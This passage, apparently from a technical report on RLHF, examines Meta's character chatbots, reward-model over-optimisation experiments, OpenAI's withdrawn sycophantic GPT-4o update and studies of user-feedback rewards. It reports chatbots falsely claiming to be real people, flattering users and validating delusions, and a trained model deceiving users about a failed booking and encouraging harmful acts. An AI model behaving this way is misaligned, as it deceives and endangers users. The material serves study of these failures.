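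Other faults came from the training text or the loss. Characters overused phrases such as "OMG" (in 4.1% of replies) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Meta used a program to remove these phrases from the example answers and the reinforcement-learning prompts, which reduced their use in live traffic by 60%. Some replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Meta cut these loops by 57.8% by excluding the end-of-message token from the DPO losses, as it had for Llama 3, and penalising very long replies.

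### Following instructions and solving problems

To test whether characters stayed in the roles their creators gave them, staff and specialists chatted with them and mildly provoked them, and an AI grader counted replies that broke the character's instructions. The share of such replies fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. On a broader set of prompts, it fell less, from about 27% to about 16% by V15.

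Raters had checked for this fault in a separate task. They tested whether a character kept to its description, marked replies that didn't, and wrote a better reply if both options failed. Their feedback therefore probably contributed to the improvement, although the training data and methods were changing at the same time.

The models did worse than ordinary Llama on several standard benchmarks. These are the scores of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama baseline and three of the character models:

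| Benchmark | Llama baseline | V2 | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.5 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

By the launch, the MATH score was 17.5 points below the baseline, a much larger alignment tax than Anthropic saw in its big models. Later versions recovered over eight of those points. General knowledge returned to the baseline, but programming got worse. Meta mixed Llama's own training data into fine-tuning to limit the losses, though it presumably cared little about programming ability in models that play fictional characters.

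Nie and colleagues highlight the rise in IFEval score from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% as a substantial gain in following instructions. The Llama baseline scored 87.5%, so the gain was mostly a recovery of an ability that V2 had lacked.

### No published rate of unsafe answers

The paper describes Meta's safety process but gives no rate of unsafe answers for any version. Its "violations" are breaches of a character's instructions. According to Nie and colleagues, the project adopted the safety standards of Llama 3.1. Classifiers screened new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, people reviewed doubtful characters, and a model had to pass automated tests and red teaming before release. The paper gives no results from these tests and no breakdown by users' age.

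The team published no measure of flattery or false statements in the characters' chats. The AI grader classed 47% of V1's replies and 63% of V8's as positive in tone, which the team counted as progress. The increase may include both welcome warmth and sycophancy.

No published numbers support the paper's concluding claim that Meta successfully optimised for safety along with engagement. A drop in false refusals is not enough evidence, because a model can refuse less either by judging requests better or by letting more harmful ones through. Only the corresponding rate of unsafe answers would show which had happened.

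### What reporters and outside testers found

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz about Meta's chatbots. Both are listed among the winning work in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Horwitz had obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. It did not require the chatbots' statements to be accurate, and it did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

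Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on romantic talk with children were mistakes that contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta still allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

The second story concerned Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. In March 2025 he was chatting on Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character made by Meta itself. It told him repeatedly that it was real, said it had feelings for him, and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. Four months after his death, Horwitz tried the characters and found that Billie and others were still flirting and suggesting meetings.

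Neither Reuters nor Nie's team says whether Billie ran on one of the fifteen versions, but both accounts concern Meta's characters on Messenger in the same period, and both involve engagement. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that claim.

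Training for engagement is a plausible cause of this behaviour, since a flirtatious reply may well hold a user's attention better than a cautious one, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this. The written rules are a more direct explanation for part of the problem. If the standards allowed a reply, a rater following them had no reason to mark it as unsafe, and could even have flagged a refusal to flirt as a false refusal. Nie and colleagues do not reproduce their guidelines for raters, so it is unknown whether that happened. A low violation rate measured against such standards would also have been weak evidence that the replies were safe.

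In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US senator Josh Hawley gave Meta until 19 September 2025 to produce every version of the standards, along with its refusal policies, evaluator guidelines and safety classifier specifications. Two weeks after the Reuters stories, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published its own tests of Meta AI. It found that the companions encouraged discussion of self-harm and other dangerous activities, ignored requests for support and pretended to be real people, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta responded to the criticism by changing its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

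Some of Meta's internal test results became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an NYU professor and expert witness in the case, cited tests in which the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. The figure probably refers to the product in Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), in which case it does not describe a chatbot that the public was using. "Up to" also means that it is the worst of several results. The account of the fifteen versions includes no figure of this kind, but this one shows that Meta did measure violations.

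Meta's more recent measures give parents a larger role. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that in October Meta added controls to the app that show parents the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations.

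## Experiments on optimising a reward model too far

While a policy trains, its developer can see the reward model's score at every step but can rarely afford to pay people to judge whether the answers are improving. Over-optimisation is easier to study in a simulation, where a score for the true quality is always available.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up a simulation that later researchers have copied:

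1. A large reward model, the gold model, takes the place of the human. Its score counts as the true quality of an answer.
2. The gold model labels pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scores higher.
3. A smaller reward model learns from these labels, as an ordinary reward model learns from raters.
4. The researchers optimise the policy against the small reward model and record both scores.

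The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing. The small reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. True scores are in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with 0 set at the starting policy's average.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Scores for a single prompt jump about like this, but the gold model's average score over many prompts rises smoothly, levels off and then falls.

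### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. They fitted one curve for best-of-N sampling without any fine-tuning and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. α sets the gain per unit of distance before the reward model's errors get worse, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows.

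The team links each constant to a kind of error. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This noise keeps α below the rise in the reward model's own score, but it can't make the true score fall. The fall, which β describes, comes mostly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

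The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small changes to the model, because its slope is infinite at zero.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of true quality and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

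### Finding the peak

The paper gives α and β only as graphs, so the values here are invented. For best-of-N sampling, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. The curve is flat where α − 2βd = 0, which puts the peak at d = α/2β = 2.5, with a true score of α²/4β = 1.0. The divergence there is 2.5², or 6.25. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt:

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | True score |
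|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

With these values, choosing from 16 answers brings most of the possible gain, and choosing from even 60,000 does little damage. A developer who samples 10 to 30 answers would be far below the number at which the gain peaks.

Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its true score peaks where α − β log d − β = 0, which gives d = e^(α/β − 1) and a score of β × d. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak is 0.74, at d = 7.4 (a divergence of d² ≈ 55). If a better reward model lowers β to 0.08, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves out to a divergence of about 245. Training that far with the first reward model would give a true score of 0.39, almost half below its peak.

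These divergences are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement. When Gao's team plotted the true score against the reward model's score rather than against KL, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

In these runs, the KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. It had the same effect on the true score as stopping early: at any given divergence, the score was the same with or without the penalty. The team warns that this may depend on the training settings. Too much caution also limits improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with online DPO. The gold model's rating peaked at 1,122 Elo points with λ = 0.002, the smallest value they tried, but at only 357 with λ = 0.1.

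### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao's reinforcement learning runs, α barely changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell steadily as the model grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation before the peak. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

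More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Gao's team found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one, which extends the limit on reward gains that Mroueh proved:

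gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and a developer knows nothing about the rest, so they can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with the number of draws.

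To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, a curve in log M explained almost as much (99.0%), and a straight line in M explained 57%. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Ten times as many comparisons would justify letting the KL divergence grow by about 2.3. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they haven't shown that the formula holds while a policy is being trained, or with human raters.

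### Several rounds

Gao and colleagues also worked out how much it should help to retrain the reward model on the policy's newest answers, on the assumption that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. After k equal rounds,

true score = d × (α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. In the example above, four rounds would raise the best true score from 0.74 to 2.96. The team expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left testing this to others.

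Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds and compared three decisions that any developer has to make.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or sampling from all the rounds to keep the total constant, still worked much better than a single round. Sampling was only slightly better than using the newest data, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying more data, up to 4,000 comparisons by the last round, rather than by preserving old examples. The first round's 1,000 comparisons were only half the number that Gao's reward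 models needed to clearly beat chance. Gao's models and training were different, but the first round may have been weak, which would make the later improvement look larger.

Restarting the policy from the original supervised model in every round, as Anthropic had done, was also safest. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the flaws they had learned, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, which limited what further training could change. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result led to steady improvement, but could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong. Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from the last, which was the worst of the three methods here.

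Combining the reward models from different rounds helped only when they were large enough. Averaging the scores of models with 70 million parameters was no better than using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of models with 160 million parameters, or taking the lowest score, came close to the results of pooling the data.

When each round used pooled data and started afresh, the gap between the reward model's score and the true score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the gain came by the third round, unlike the steady growth in Gao's formula. When the researchers compared the full spread of the two models' scores instead of the averages, the difference grew again at high divergences in every round.

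Retraining the reward model can make over-optimisation worse, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026). The policy writes the answers from which the next reward model learns, so it influences the scores it will later receive. Ordinary training ignores this influence. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* proves that a policy trained to account for it would maximise the reward plus a second term, which measures how training on an answer would shift the reward model's future scores. Without that term, a policy can exploit an error in the reward model and then produce data that reinforces the error. In small simulations, this happened mostly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality of answers. Adding an approximate version of the term prevented the collapse in the simulations and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

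### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and handling questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

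The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik's team had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in a set of standard tests, and their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, a version of Tülu 3 8B, with PPO. The last two columns cover different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other:

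| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three made deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

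The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised that to 54.5, while one with a benchmark score of 55.6 raised it to 60.7. The benchmark was useful for ruling out very bad reward models, but among the good ones it mattered more whether the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy. Best-of-N chooses among answers that the original policy writes, whereas PPO changes the answers, and a reward model that ranks the original answers well may not rank the changed ones well. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

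*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the strongest reward models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark scores by training an 8-billion-parameter policy on each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed.

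Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors hardly matter and others help. In their simplest model, training pushes an answer up by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the average reward is 0.2, a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.4 and a probability of 30% is pushed up by 0.06, but an excellent one with a reward of 1.0 and a probability of 1% by only 0.008. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer below average is less accurate but prevents this. Accuracy measures that take these differences between errors into account usually predicted the results of RLHF better, though sometimes still poorly.

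Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch in generative reward models, which write their verdict as text. Some of these judges wrote out reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight settings the verdict-only judges trained policies that the gold model rated higher at their peak. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

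Developers who use a ready-made reward model therefore add their own safeguards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented chat model, used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model for its final stage of training. This stage subtracted a penalty for long answers from the score, and the released version came from iteration 29 of the run. The prompts came from comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, but the training did not use the raters' choices.

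### When the gold model is wrong too

The gold-model experiments use one model's score as the truth. Gao's gold model was trained on the choices of InstructGPT's contractors, which reward models of that kind predicted only about 70% of the time. The gold model also made visible mistakes. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the one that the small reward model scored highest called a pothole "a structural vulnerability". The gold model gave this answer 0.55, a higher score than it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

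If the gold model and the small reward model make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement that a person would not see. Over-optimisation as judged by human raters could therefore begin earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues mention this overlap as a reason their results might not carry over. Their set-up, like Anthropic's test with two halves of its data, also misses the raters' own errors.

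Related models probably share mistakes. Malik's team had reward models rank answers from eight language models and found that the reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its close relatives. In the story-writing experiment, the gold model, the judges and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, as did the judges that performed better. Raychev and colleagues therefore had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance, so the main result may partly reflect the gold model's preferences.

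In one setting, 94% of the stories from the winning policy opened with the same line. Human raters might have missed this too, because a person comparing two stories at a time can't see how the others begin.

Some of the evidence does not depend on a gold model related to the reward models being tested. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 reward models and still found diminishing gains from extra comparisons. The collapse in *R-Align* appeared in tests of ability, and the collapse of Meta's version 12 appeared in users' behaviour. These results make it likely that over-optimisation also happens with human preferences, but they don't show where the peak lies. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL divergence found safe in a simulation is also safe for a model trained on people's choices.

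## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. On the 24th and 25th OpenAI replaced it with a retrained version of the same name, then withdrew that version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Unlike Meta's version 12, which had done badly when Meta tested it on users, OpenAI's update did well in the same kind of test because the users who tried it liked it.

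OpenAI published the main account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's release note, which BGR quoted, mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, which it could do without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

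According to OpenAI, the withdrawn version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users had posted. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user wrote that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT insisted the user was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports, but they fit OpenAI's description.

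### A reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, each answer received several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users liked it. The weights on these rewards determined what the model learned to do.

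The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory from earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this could happen. All its numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two rewards, and w is the weight on the one from thumbs:

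total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward.

After a row with a manager, a user asks whether to resign tonight. A careful answer suggests sleeping on it, and scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on thumbs. A flattering answer praises the user's courage, and scores 0.5 and 0.9. The last column applies the formula for the ideal policy, with λ = 0.02 and a starting policy that gives each answer half the time:

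| Weight w | Careful answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 73% |

The flattering answer wins once w passes 0.375. If the old version had w = 0.2 and two proposed changes each added 0.1, either change would look safe when tested alone, but the two together would make flattery the usual answer, even though the scores of the two answers stay the same. OpenAI's changes were more complicated, because new data or memory can alter an answer's scores as well as the balance between rewards.

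### How sure OpenAI was of the cause

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It has not published results from retraining the model with one of the changes left out (an ablation). Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

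The thumbs reward is a plausible cause but probably not the only one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the problem began before the April version. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the earlier sycophancy.

It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected these ratings for years, seemed to be training on them in this way for the first time. But the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Both accounts can be true if earlier versions learned from the ratings in some other way and the separate reward was new.

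### Experiments with users' reactions as a reward

The closest published substitute for the missing ablation comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on one reward. That reward came from a model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart to an answer. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test:

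| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% gain meant 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The tone became more cheerful, and answers from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions. These answers also tended to close the conversation, because users often leave a heart when saying goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes produced a goodbye turn after turn. Han's team reported that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the team's own scores for both fell.

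The reward model also had two other faults that matter for safety. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which users rarely like. The team relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias against refusals. For future work, the team suggested counting hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, whereas in a weighted sum, popularity can make up for a poor score elsewhere.

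The experiment shows that a reward based on users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality even at a low weight. It did not measure sycophancy, and it used hearts rather than thumbs-ups. Meta's character team also decided against training directly on thumbs ratings, partly because those ratings rewarded flattery.

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence because some simulated users rewarded it for supporting harmful wishes. In another task, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users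 couldn't see the error.

When only 2% of the simulated users could be won over in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and still behaved well with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often barely rose. The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how often real users would do so, but it does show how a test that averages over users could miss serious harm to a few.

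### Why the checks before release missed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of check on the April update:

- **Offline tests** run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but no test that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process.
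- **Safety tests** could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm. They also covered questions about suicide and health. Flattering a well-meaning user about a bad plan largely fell outside them.
- **A/B tests** gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.
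- **Hands-on testing**, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", produced the only warning. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to get. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. Ziegler's team had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same people who had trained it, and here both the training and the test used thumbs-up ratings, even if the users differed. In Han's experiment, too, the version with the most obvious fault received the most hearts.

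The two accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company knew its testers were uneasy but released the update because of the good results with users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

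OpenAI also had less excuse for lacking a sycophancy test than for using a misleading test. The Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already included a rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI listed its planned changes in the two statements. Later evidence comes mainly from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 addendum with further tests by the company, and its *Model Release Notes* up to May 2026.

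| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Done for GPT-5, with published results |
| Broaden the other behaviour tests | Partly done: the October addendum includes a new test set for emotional reliance |
| Let users choose between personalities | Done |
| Use public input to shape default behaviour | Partly done: the September 2025 Model Spec drew on a public consultation |
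| Announce small updates and their known limitations | Partly done |
| Block releases over personality, deception or unreliability | Not documented |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Not documented |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" trial before some releases | The release notes mention none |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback | Not documented |

OpenAI now announces even small changes of tone. It listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but not for several later updates to the default chat model. In a note dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on its Standard and Light settings, and had accidentally shortened it on the Extended setting as well. The release notes have no entry from January about these changes.

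In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in answers flagged for their content. The checks before release had again missed a problem.

Outsiders could not verify most of the fixes. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details, arranged independent verification or disclosed what results a model must achieve before release. It also quoted the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, questioned the fixes in a post titled *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025).

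OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and critics objected to this too. In the statement of 2 May, it defended the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Its closest response to the objection is its pledge to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it has not explained how it measures that.

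When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The default model's sycophancy score on OpenAI's offline test was about a third of GPT-4o's. In the invented example with w = 0.4, suppose the flattering answer has a sycophancy score of 0.8 and the careful one 0.1. Subtracting a tenth of these scores brings the totals to 0.58 and 0.63, so the careful answer again scores higher, even though thumbs feedback has the same weight as before.

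The GPT-5 system card does not say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings remained a reward signal for the chat models. It says that OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, on signals that include how often users prefer a response. Training the router does not change what the chat models have learned.

### After the rollback

ChatGPT still flattered users after the rollback. OpenAI had returned to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the sycophantic versions Altman had described. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was in general use for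 only a few days, so it can't account for problems that continued through the spring and summer.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were. OpenAI expressed sympathy, said it was reviewing the filing, and acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so most or all of these conversations came before the April update.

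Seven more suits followed on 6 November. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups behind them, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's original release without proper testing, and that the model isolated people and contributed to some of their deaths. A lawyer for the other group told Fortune that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users". These allegations concern GPT-4o as a whole and don't establish that the thumbs reward caused any of the deaths.

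OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Around that time it admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But some paying users missed GPT-4o's warmth and asked for more time to move their work to another model, so OpenAI restored it. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

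When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final removal on 29 January, it wrote that feedback from the model's supporters had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. One reason it gave for the removal was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people and reported that many were angry, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, people briefed on the decision gave another reason, which was that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers through the API.

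## Experiments on flattery, persuasive errors and pleasing the grader

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so its history can't show which of them made the model sycophantic. Controlled experiments can test separately whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, whether a reward model learns that preference, and how far training then amplifies it. Researchers at Anthropic published an early set of such experiments in October 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI's update.

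### Convincing flattery against the truth

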